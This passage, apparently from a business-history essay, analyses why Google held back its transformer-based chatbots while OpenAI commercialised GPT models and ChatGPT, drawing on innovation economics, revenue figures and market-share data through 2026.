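In the announcement, Google cited safety and bias as its reasons for not offering even a research demonstration. It said it might release the trained model to researchers in the following months, but it did not. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, pressed Google to make the chatbot more widely available. People familiar with the decisions told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that executives had refused to let outside researchers test it, to add it to Google's voice assistant or to release a public demonstration. In at least one case, the executives said it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 to found Character.AI.

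By then Meena had become LaMDA. Google demonstrated it at its developer conference in May 2021 by having it speak as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The largest version was a decoder-only model with 137 billion weights. Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words for almost 58 days, using 1,024 of its own chips. Much of the further work went into controlling what it said. The model wrote several candidate replies, dropped those it rated unsafe, and ranked the rest by whether they were sensible, specific and interesting. It could also look up facts before answering.

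Most people first heard of LaMDA in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed Lemoine the next month. In August, Google began letting people on a waiting list try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, to collect feedback on its mistakes. Google sharply limited the mistakes LaMDA could make by offering only three narrow exercises, including one in which the chatbot would talk only about dogs.

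### The incentive to wait and the incentive to pre-empt

In economic theory, an established firm has reasons both to hold back and to hurry. The argument for holding back dates to a 1962 article in which the economist Kenneth Arrow compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to a competitive industry. As Winter restates it, competing firms produce more than a monopolist would, so a saving on each unit is worth more in a competitive industry.

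Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P, and an invention lowers the cost of each unit from 60 to 50. Competing firms sell at cost, so before the invention they charge 60 and sell 40 units. An inventor who charges these firms a royalty of just under 10 per unit earns almost 400. A monopolist with the old technology earns the most, 400, by selling 20 units at 80. With the new technology, it sells 25 units at 75 and earns 625. The invention adds only 225 to the monopolist's profit because the other 400 replaces what it was already earning, which is called the replacement effect.

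Google was in a similar position with Search. Whenever people asked a chatbot a question instead of using the search engine, Google would lose some of its existing income. A start-up had no search income to lose, so all of its chatbot revenue would be a gain.

But Winter points out that Arrow assumed only the monopolist could make the invention, which left it safe from competition. Google could not assume this, because it had published the transformer's design. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed why the threat of a rival can reverse Arrow's result. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but if a rival enters, the monopolist earns 60 and the rival earns 25. The monopolist would pay up to 40 to keep the rival out, while the rival would pay only up to 25 to get in. The monopolist has more at stake because competition lowers the two firms' combined profit, here from 100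 to 85.

Which incentive is stronger depends on how likely a rival is to launch. Let an incumbent earn 100 if nobody launches a chatbot, 90 if it launches one itself, and 60 if a rival does so first. If p is the chance of a rival's launch, waiting is worth

100(1 − p) + 60p = 100 − 40p

on average. Launching is worth 90, so the incumbent gains from it only if 100 − 40p is less than 90, which means a p above 25%. An incumbent that puts the chance at 10% expects 96 from waiting and will sensibly wait. At 50% it expects only 80, so it should launch.

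The threshold depends on the other assumptions. If reputational damage from a chatbot's errors would reduce the value of a launch by a further 10, to 80, the threshold rises to 50%. It is also 50% if the incumbent believes that it could catch up quickly and still earn 80 after a rival's launch. The example also favours pre-emption because Gilbert and Newbery were writing about patents, which can shut a rival out, whereas launching a chatbot does not stop anyone else from launching one. If the incumbent's 90 fell to 70 whenever a rival followed, it would again need to put the chance of a rival's launch above 50% to justify launching first.

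### Testing the explanations

**The threat to search advertising** is the explanation closest to Arrow's. In 2021, Search and related services brought in $149 billion of the $258 billion in revenue earned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Amr Awadallah, a former Google executive, said in December 2022 that if Google gave people a perfect answer to every query, they would not click on any ads. Around the time of the 2017 paper, Shazeer had proposed abandoning the search index and training one huge transformer instead. Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, has recalled that he thought the idea was ridiculous.

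Google's releases fit the explanation that it was protecting Search advertising. It used BERT to improve Search within about a year, but kept the chatbots that might have replaced some searches inside the company. Fear of errors would have led to the same choices, because a chatbot generates its own statements, while BERT only helps choose among other people's pages. Protecting Search also does not explain why Google kept Meena from outside researchers, since a small demonstration would hardly have affected advertising. No executive who has since explained the delay has given advertising as the reason, though they might be reluctant to admit it.

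**Cost per answer** was a concern. Illia Polosukhin, a co-inventor of the transformer who had worked on answering questions in Search, said that anything on the search page had to be very cheap and respond within milliseconds. Google needed its specialised AI chips to run some versions of BERT in Search, even though BERT was small by later standards. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that answering half of Google's queries with 50-word AI responses could add $6 billion a year to its costs.

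That was about a tenth of Alphabet's profit after tax in 2022, which is a good reason not to give every search user a chatbot at once. It is a weak reason to refuse a limited trial or a paid service, because Google could have capped the cost. Cost therefore explains the slow change to Search better than it explains the absence of a separate chatbot.

**Fear of errors and reputational harm** is the explanation with the best first-hand support. Google gave this reason for withholding Meena in 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT made the decision look like a mistake. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company was moving more cautiously than a start-up because it faced much more "reputational risk". Shazeer, who wanted to launch, similarly says that large companies see too much risk to their brands to release anything fun. The explanation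 is probably right, since people on both sides of the argument over launching give it.

Other companies' experience made the fear reasonable. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days in November 2022 because it produced confident nonsense. People also relied on Google for facts in a way they did not rely on OpenAI, so the same mistake would have harmed Google more.

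In a talk at Stanford University in December 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave two reasons why the company was not the first to turn the transformer into a commercial success. He said Google had been too scared to show people chatbots because they say foolish things, and that it had not taken the transformer seriously enough or invested enough in the computing power to scale it up. His account is more persuasive than one that mentions only caution, because the second reason admits a misjudgement.

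**Scattered research priorities** could explain that underinvestment. Advisor Perspectives cites an estimate that Google had 7,133 people working on AI in 2023, compared with about 150 AI researchers at OpenAI. Former employees said ideas needed approval from several layers of managers. They also said that Google Brain, the research division behind much of the transformer work, lacked a clear direction, so many researchers were preoccupied with their careers and getting their names on papers.

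After Jakob Uszkoreit and several colleagues published promising results on attention in 2016, the others soon left to use them in various Google products, and he had to find new collaborators for a bigger project. Computing power was also hard to pool, according to David Luan, who worked on language models at OpenAI and later at Google. Google gave its researchers credits for computer time, so anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade many colleagues to give up theirs.

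This helps to explain the years up to 2020. Uszkoreit believes Google could have had a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 as early as 2019, a year before GPT-3 came out. The explanation is weaker for 2021 and 2022, when Google had LaMDA and then PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3. By then Google had concentrated enough computing power on language models but had not decided to release one.

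Polosukhin's explanation is that Google set **a high bar for new products**. "Google doesn't move unless [an idea is] a billion-dollar business," he told the Bloomberg columnist. That bar was understandable for a company of Google's size, since a billion dollars was only 0.4% of Alphabet's revenue in 2021. But nobody could have shown in 2020 that a chatbot would earn that much without releasing one. Polosukhin left Google in early 2017, so his comment is evidence about the company's general habits, not about its decisions on Meena and LaMDA.

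Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has given a more favourable account, in which waiting had advantages. He has said that it is not clear a Google chatbot would have done as well if it had come first, and that the company could do more once people had seen how the technology worked. In October 2025 he added that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, but that the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. His account is close to Lieberman's advice that a large company should watch a new market and enter as growth begins.

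Pichai may be right that waiting hurt Google less than it first appeared to, but Google does not seem to have waited deliberately. A company that is waiting for a rival to open the market should have a product ready for that moment. Google instead reacted with alarm, reassigning teams within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and did not open its own chatbot, Bard, to the public until March 2023.

Google expected to gain less from a launch because it feared errors, and it had a lot of Search income to lose. It also seems to have underestimated the chance that someone else would launch first. That mistake is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI had been building transformers and publishing the results since 2018.

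### Too many uses for one company

Google may have found it harder to profit from the transformer because it was useful for so many tasks. *Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021), which Teece co-wrote, explains why the inventor of an enabling technology, which works in many markets, usually keeps a smaller share of its value than the inventor of something narrower.

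Patents protect a general technology less well than a specialised one. The inventor has to foresee the uses, write claims that cover them, and watch for infringement in industries it may know little about. Complementary assets are also harder to assemble, because each market needs its own. A general technology costs more to design but may fit each market less well. For example, a laser made for both factories and skin clinics may suit neither perfectly.

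Their example is Echelon, a Silicon Valley company that in 1990 launched LonWorks, a technology for connecting automated equipment. LonWorks could be used in factories, homes, public utilities and transport, and Echelon tried to sell to all of them, but it lacked the sales channels and expertise for so many industries. Tens of millions of devices came to use LonWorks standards, yet Echelon was sold for only $45 million in 2018.

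Gambardella and colleagues also used a survey of people named on European patent applications from 2003 to 2005 to study 7,290 inventions. For narrow technologies, owners with stronger legal protection tended to license more and use the inventions less in their own products, as Teece's theory predicts. Where the owner lacked complementary assets, a one-standard-deviation increase in protection raised the chance of licensing or selling the invention by 1.9 percentage points. For technologies with many uses, they found no statistically significant effect. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a full test, and the effects are small even for narrow technologies.

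Only part of the argument fits Google. Its patent lawyers foresaw many uses, and the 2017 decoder-only filing mentions translation, speech recognition, answering questions, summarising documents, describing images and predicting medical treatments. Google also had far more complementary assets than Echelon, and Gambardella and colleagues recommend that an inventor with many such assets enter as many markets as it can. The supposed disadvantage of generality was also smaller, since the transformer beat specialised translation systems and most specialised parsers from the start.

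The argument is more convincing as an explanation of where Google's attention went. Google had many products that could use the transformer, including a search engine and a translation service, which OpenAI lacked. Google therefore had worthwhile uses for the transformer every year without building a chatbot. Improving Search or Translate gave a quick and fairly safe return, but each improvement occupied people who might have worked on something new.

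Gambardella and colleagues suggest that inventors that cannot enter every market themselves should license their technology widely and leave each use to companies that already know their customers. Selling access to a language model through an API does much the same. Google could have sold this access through its cloud business, but it did not announce an API for its large language models until March 2023, almost three years after OpenAI.

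## OpenAI, 2018 to 2022: from a research model to ChatGPT

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to publish its research and share its technology. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) traces it to a dinner that Sam Altman, later its chief executive, hosted that July. Google had recently bought DeepMind, a leading AI company in London, and the guests worried that Google would monopolise advanced AI. The laboratory they founded later built its business on the transformer, which Google had invented. It made ChatGPT largely from published methods, but kept more of its own work private as its models became more valuable.

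### GPT-1 and Google's published work

OpenAI released its first GPT model, GPT-1, in 2018. It had about 100 million weights. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) says that the model "largely follows the original transformer work". OpenAI took its decoder-only form from the January 2018 Google paper on generating Wikipedia articles.

The training method had precedents too. A model is first pre-trained to predict the next token in ordinary text, which is plentiful, and then fine-tuned for a particular task on examples that people have labelled, which are scarce. Other researchers had already combined the two steps using recurrent networks, which had trouble connecting words that were far apart.

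OpenAI's contribution was to apply this method to a transformer and to find a way of presenting very different tasks to the same model. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers made one sequence for each possible answer, containing the passage, the question and that answer, and had the model score them all. They pre-trained GPT-1 on more than 7,000 unpublished books, whose long stretches of continuous text helped it learn connections across many sentences. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. For example, it chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system.

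GPT-1 was still a long way from a product, because each new use needed its own labelled examples and its own round of training.

### Scaling up

GPT-2 followed in 2019, with a similar design but 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from millions of web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that it could do some tasks without fine-tuning. It scored 55 out of 100 on a test of answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four older systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

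OpenAI at first withheld the full model, saying it was too dangerous to release. Two recent master's graduates then recreated it, and OpenAI released the original, according to a *Wired* article excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI's Text Generator Is Going Commercial* (2020). Once OpenAI had described its method, keeping the weights secret did little to stop others from reproducing a model of that size.

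GPT-3 was much harder to copy. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes its approach as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. On the test where GPT-2 had scored 55, it scored 81.5 with no examples in the prompt and 85 with a few. On a set of real questions from Google users, it got 29.9% right, compared with 36.6% for a version of Google's T5 model trained for the task. But customers could now adapt a model to a task by putting a few examples in the prompt, without collecting thousands of labelled examples or training the model further.

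The papers' own figures show how much more computation OpenAI used.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Operations to train | Multiple of the 2017 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big transformer (2017) | Google | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| BERT-Large (2018) | Google | 355 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 23 |
| T5-11B (2019) | Google | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 1,400 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 13,700 |

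Vaswani and colleagues trained their transformer on eight chips for three and a half days. They assumed that each chip did 9.5 trillion operations a second, which gives a total of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues counted six operations per weight for each token, and 6 × 174.6 billion weights × 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations. At the 2017 rate, the eight-chip machine would have needed about 130 years to do that much work.

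The ratio of almost 14,000 is approximate, because the first figure is based on the speed of the chips and the second on the number of weights and tokens. Brown and colleagues counted three operations per weight per token for encoder-decoder models, since each token passes through only half of the network. By that count, training the 2017 model, with its 213 million weights and roughly 15 billion tokens, took about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the ratio rises to about 33,000.

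GPT-3 also took almost ten times as much computation as T5, and Google had more computing power than OpenAI. OpenAI was willing to spend so much on one model partly because its researchers had found that prediction errors fell smoothly as models grew, so a larger model was a fairly predictable investment. Mistakes were expensive at this scale, however. A bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and the researchers decided that they could not afford to train it again. (Their checks suggested that the effect on most scores was small.)

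Building large language models took expertise as well as money. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion of GPT-3, reports that one participant compared such models to large particle accelerator experiments, because both need many people with different skills. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which OpenAI gained by building each model in turn.

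### What Microsoft supplied

OpenAI could not have paid for GPT-3 and its successors as a nonprofit. Its founding donors had pledged $1 billion, but Kahn reports that, according to tax records, only a fraction of it arrived. By 2019 OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm, which could raise money from investors in return for a capped share of future profits.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its "preferred partner" for commercialising its technology. Each had something the other needed. Microsoft was building an expensive cluster of AI chips, but it had a reputation for trailing its rivals in AI and had failed to hire a famous AI scientist. OpenAI had the scientists and was spending heavily on computing. It then trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

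Microsoft also had customers and a sales force. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that hiring thousands of salespeople might have changed what the company was, and that it was "pretty amazing" to have a partner that had already done so. Microsoft later sold access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. So OpenAI got its complementary assets by contract, as Teece thinks EMI should have done with Siemens.

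OpenAI gave Microsoft a large share of any future profit in return for its investment. Microsoft invested another $2 billion without announcing it, then agreed in January 2023 to put in up to $10 billion more. According to documents that Kahn saw, once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their money, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back its $13 billion, then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. The whole investment was only about 15% of Microsoft's pre-tax earnings in the previous 12 months.

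Microsoft could also become a competitor. In September 2020, OpenAI announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). EMI had taken a similar risk when it licensed its scanner to Toshiba, but OpenAI had less choice. Its projected costs for 2022 included $416 million for computing and data, more than four times what it spent on staff.

### Selling access without releasing the model

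OpenAI opened its API in June 2020. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) described it as the company's first step into the corporate world. Most AI services at the time did one job, such as translation. OpenAI's API took any text and returned a continuation, so customers could try it on almost any task in English. Early users included the study app Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit.

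The general-purpose design came from published research, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI added a way to charge for a model without handing over anything a rival could take apart. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing GPT-3 itself: selling access would help pay for research, smaller companies could not run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. Former employees told Kahn that the talk of safety was often a cover for protecting the business. Their claim is hard to judge from outside, though OpenAI did review every customer's application before it could go live, and it openly listed money first among its reasons.

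The API brought in little money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. The API was more useful for learning about customers. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn that the company had no idea writing software would be one of GPT-3's most popular uses until it saw people doing it.

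### One use: writing code

OpenAI developed that use into Codex, a GPT model that it trained further on public code. A version of Codex powered Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot came from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that runs a site where many programmers store their work. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) collected 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. To test the model, they wrote 164 new problems and ran its answers to see whether they worked. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion weights, solved 28.8% of the problems on its first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one working answer for 70.2%.

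The transformer, public code and the idea of automatic code completion were available to others. OpenAI added the fine-tuning, a better test and, through GitHub, a way to reach programmers where they already worked. The model may have been easier to match than GPT-3. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a model trained on ordinary text made training faster but did not improve the final result. A rival with enough computing power could therefore have trained a similar model on public code alone.

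Hiring from Google also helped OpenAI. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, moved to OpenAI and co-wrote the Codex paper. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, had also worked at Google.

### Making the answers usable

GPT-3 continued text, which is not always what a user wants. When someone asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote more story prompts instead of a story. OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers had developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games, and some, including a team at OpenAI, had since used it to improve summaries.

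*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to the much wider range of requests that OpenAI's customers made. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a sample of prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. They then adjusted the first model so that its answers scored well with the second. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

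The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, so for a company selling answers, this training was a much better investment than a bigger model.

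Many of the prompts came from people trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, which gave OpenAI an advantage over laboratories without customers. Almost half of the requests were for generated text such as stories, whereas public datasets contained mostly tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two collections of public datasets, one of them Google's FLAN. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an intermediate model 73% of the time, but they preferred the FLAN version's answers to the intermediate model's only 30% of the time. The test favoured InstructGPT because it used requests from OpenAI's own customers, but those were the requests that people were making, and OpenAI had them because it had started selling early.

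### An unexpected success

OpenAI began work on what became ChatGPT in early 2022, mainly to improve its models through conversation. ChatGPT relied on methods that were familiar by then, using a successor to GPT-3 and a version of the InstructGPT training adapted to dialogue. Google's LaMDA was also a large decoder-only model tuned for conversation. OpenAI's main addition at this stage was a free website where anyone could sign up and type.

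Brockman told Kahn that early testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about, so OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions instead. That failed, partly because OpenAI lacked the right data. The company returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort, and Brockman admits he doubted that it would work. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview".

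Other evidence supports the executives' accounts of being surprised by ChatGPT's success, although they have good reason to tell such a story because it makes the success seem more remarkable. A news report quoted by the programmer Willison (2023) describes a betting pool among staff on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know it had happened.

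OpenAI's financial forecasts are stronger evidence, because investors would have relied on them. In documents that Kahn saw in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, OpenAI predicted revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. OpenAI was raising money at the time, which would have been a reason to exaggerate, but the forecast still turned out to be far too low.

OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was just $28 million, mostly from the API, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). It lost about $540 million that year. In February 2023 it began selling ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of the chatbot. By August the company was taking in about $80 million a month, Fortune (2023) reported, so it earned more in two weeks than in all of 2022. At the end of the year, Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama* that annualized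 revenue had passed $1.6 billion. That figure is a run rate, so it reflects how fast the company was growing more than what it had earned. *The New York Times*, quoted by Willison (2024), put ChatGPT's actual revenue for 2023 at $700 million, three and a half times what OpenAI had forecast for the entire company.

ChatGPT explains only part of OpenAI's commercial success, since OpenAI also released a much better model, GPT-4, in March 2023. But OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 for more than two years before ChatGPT without building a big business. The public needed a model that followed instructions and an easy way to try it, and OpenAI did not offer both until it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

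### Why OpenAI launched and Google did not

OpenAI had no search engine, so it did not face the replacement effect that gave Google a reason to wait. Unlike Google, it also needed money. OpenAI said in 2020 that commercial products were one way to make sure it had enough funding to succeed. With only $28 million in revenue and far higher costs, OpenAI had a lot to gain from a popular product.

OpenAI also narrowed its broad research agenda mostly to language after Altman became chief executive in 2019. Sutskever and Altman have defended this as a bet on the most promising research. Some former employees told Kahn that pressure to work on language models grew after Microsoft invested, partly because those models could make money soon. Both explanations can be true. With a staff of around 300 in early 2023, OpenAI could not have both trained models like GPT-3 and pursued many other projects.

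OpenAI's decision to concentrate on larger models looks wise now because it succeeded. If larger models had stopped improving, OpenAI would have had little else to sell, while Google could have absorbed the loss. The narrower focus also lost OpenAI some of its staff, since disagreements over commercial priorities contributed to the departure of the group that founded Anthropic in 2021.

OpenAI delayed GPT-2 and at first opened its API only to selected customers, so it was not simply more reckless than Google. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* quotes an engineering manager who joined OpenAI in October 2020, when its group for turning research into products was brand new. Over the next two years that group learned how to run a model for paying customers and watch for misuse. Google had far more experience of running services for the public, but not of letting the public use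 a general-purpose text generator.

### Whether OpenAI was first

Google put a transformer into a commercial product before OpenAI did. It was using BERT in Search by October 2019, eight months before OpenAI opened its API. Search was free to use, but Google made money from it by selling ads, so this was commercial use.

OpenAI was also not the first to sell a product built on a GPT model. In July 2019, Synced (2019) described Deep TabNine, a code completion tool developed by Jacob Jackson, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo. According to *Programmer's Helper*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Deep TabNine used GPT-2 and was trained on two million files from GitHub. A licence cost $49 for an individual and $99 for a business. In November 2019, also before OpenAI released its API, Microsoft (2019) announced that its coding assistant, IntelliCode, could suggest whole lines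 of code using a model that extended GPT-2. Both products benefited from OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2, as OpenAI had benefited from Google's decision to publish the transformer.

OpenAI has a stronger claim to have been the first to sell general access to a large language model. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reports that the API began as a free two-month trial, so sales date from the second half of 2020. Chatbots already existed, but ChatGPT was the first one based on a large language model to attract a mass audience, and paid subscriptions followed within about three months.

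"First commercial deployment" is therefore accurate only for general-purpose language models that customers pay to use. OpenAI followed others in using transformers commercially but built the first large business on them, much like the early leaders that Golder and Tellis studied.

The market for code completion shows how much the definition matters, because Deep TabNine, a GPT-based tool, was on sale before Copilot existed. In OpenAI's 2021 test, the largest free Tabnine model solved 2.6% of the problems on its first attempt, less than a tenth of Codex's score. OpenAI designed the test and did not include Tabnine's paid models, so the gap between the paid products may have been smaller. Still, Tabnine had a two-year head start but had already fallen behind a newer model backed by far more computing power.

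## How much of OpenAI's early lead lasted

At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of what customers spent on generative AI models. Microsoft, which sold services built on OpenAI's models, received another 30%, and Google received 7%. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, attribute OpenAI's position to its first-mover advantage. Some of Lieberman and Montgomery's three sources of that advantage lasted longer than others. OpenAI's technological lead was gone in about a year, its hold on consumers has proved much stronger, and switching costs did little to keep business customers.

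### The technological lead

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That September, when Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper, GPT-4 was still well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4.

Their count comes from LMSYS, a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. The ratings work as they do in chess. If model A is rated Δ points above model B, the chance that people prefer A's answer is

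P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024, OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and Google's had 1,303, so people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 55% of the time. They would prefer it 58% of the time over the answer from Anthropic's best model, which was in fourth place, and 71% of the time over the answer from the original GPT-4, which had 1,186 points. OpenAI had improved a great deal since the original GPT-4, but its rivals had improved almost as much.

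A leaderboard of everyday requests may hide differences on hard problems. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used an index of tests in mathematics, science, programming and other skills, and found much the same timing. GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each led for roughly a year. From about April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each led briefly. OpenAI regained the lead with o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. The improvement was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but competitors soon had reasoning models too. By December 2025 the leader was changing more often, and each new leader was only slightly better than the last.

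Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and its Grok-2 model reached the leaderboard's top three within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

In Winter's formula, an innovator's early profit depends on its margin and on the time before rivals arrive. OpenAI had about a year with GPT-4 before rivals arrived, and margins then came under pressure. In less than 20 months, OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92%. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's ability fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

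If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-4, it would soon have had almost nothing to sell. It released seven updates in those 20 months, several of them shortly after a competitor had taken first place on the leaderboard. Like Samsung in memory chips, OpenAI stayed near the front by paying for each new generation, which any rival with enough money can also do.

### ChatGPT's hold on consumers

A well-known name and a place in people's daily habits are also scarce resources, and ChatGPT was the first assistant to gain them. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower of how many different people used each assistant through its app or website, as of the end of May 2026.

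| | Share of assistant users | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 662 million |
| Claude | 10.3% | 245 million |

ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% a year later, according to Digital Applied (2026). It dropped below half for the first time in March 2026.

Multi-homing, or using more than one assistant, makes these shares a misleading measure of whether ChatGPT is steadily losing customers. Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT and nobody uses anything else. If 50 of them also start using Gemini, the two assistants' user counts add up to 150, and ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 67% even though it has lost no one.

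Sensor Tower seems to calculate each assistant's share from the sum of all the assistants' audiences, which counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. Dividing each assistant's user count by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which must be that sum if the shares add up to 100%. The number of different people could be anywhere from 1.1 billion, if everyone who uses a rival also uses ChatGPT, to 2.4 billion, if nobody uses more than one assistant. ChatGPT therefore reaches between 46% and 100% of the people who use an assistant.

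ChatGPT's audience grew while its share fell. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* reports that in May 2026 ChatGPT became the fastest mobile app to reach a billion monthly users, ahead of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Rivals gained users too, and Google did so partly through products people already had, but the figures don't measure how many of those users stopped using ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's lead is larger when measured by visits than by users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT's app and website received 61.35 billion of the 76 billion visits to six chatbots in September 2026. If people opened every assistant equally often, ChatGPT's share of visits would be close to its share of users, so many people counted as users of a rival seem to open it only occasionally. But the estimates of visits and users come from different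 firms and cover different sets of assistants, and the visit count presumably leaves out AI features inside other products, where Google is strong.

Time spent gives a third ranking. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek took nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Claude was not among them, although it had a tenth of all assistant users by May. In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) still ranked ChatGPT as the most-used assistant, with Gemini and Claude gaining quickly and Grok's growth largely stalled.

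Four years after its release, ChatGPT is still the consumer leader, even though its rivals' models have been about as good for more than half of that time. Switching chatbots is easy, so brand and habit are the most likely reasons. But four years is not long by historical standards. Golder and Tellis found that the typical pioneer in product categories that began after the Second World War had led for five years.

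### Whether more users make a better model

ChatGPT's huge audience might also protect OpenAI by giving it training data. Users reveal what they want from a chatbot and where it fails, and the company can use their requests and ratings to train a better model. A better model attracts more users, who provide more data. If this loop is strong enough, the firm with the most users pulls further ahead and followers never catch up.

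Such a loop could close a competitive market to new entrants. In *Competition between AI foundation models*, Schrepel and Pentland (2025) describe competition between models as strong and dynamic, but warn that the market could end up "frozen by a handful of players".

InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on its own users' requests, is good evidence that user data can help. However, paid contractors, whom a competitor could also hire, judged the model's answers, while OpenAI's customers supplied a realistic sample of requests. A company needs some users to collect such a sample, but it may not need a billion of them.

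The record since 2023 suggests that the user-data loop is weak, at least for a model's general ability. OpenAI had far more users than any other laboratory in 2023 and 2024, yet rivals almost caught up. If user data had been decisive, OpenAI's models should have pulled further ahead. Anthropic briefly topped the leaderboard in March 2024 with a much smaller audience. xAI had no chatbot users when it started, although it had close ties to Musk's social network, X.

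This evidence does not rule out a smaller effect, because OpenAI might have lost its lead even sooner without its users' data. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans's distinction between training data and input data, which a model draws on while answering. Training data mainly affects whether a firm can enter the market, while input data affects the quality of its service more directly. A person's earlier conversations with ChatGPT are input data. They may make its answers more useful to that person without making the model better for other people. Their main benefit to OpenAI would then be to discourage that person from switching to a competitor, which would mean leaving the conversations behind or moving them.

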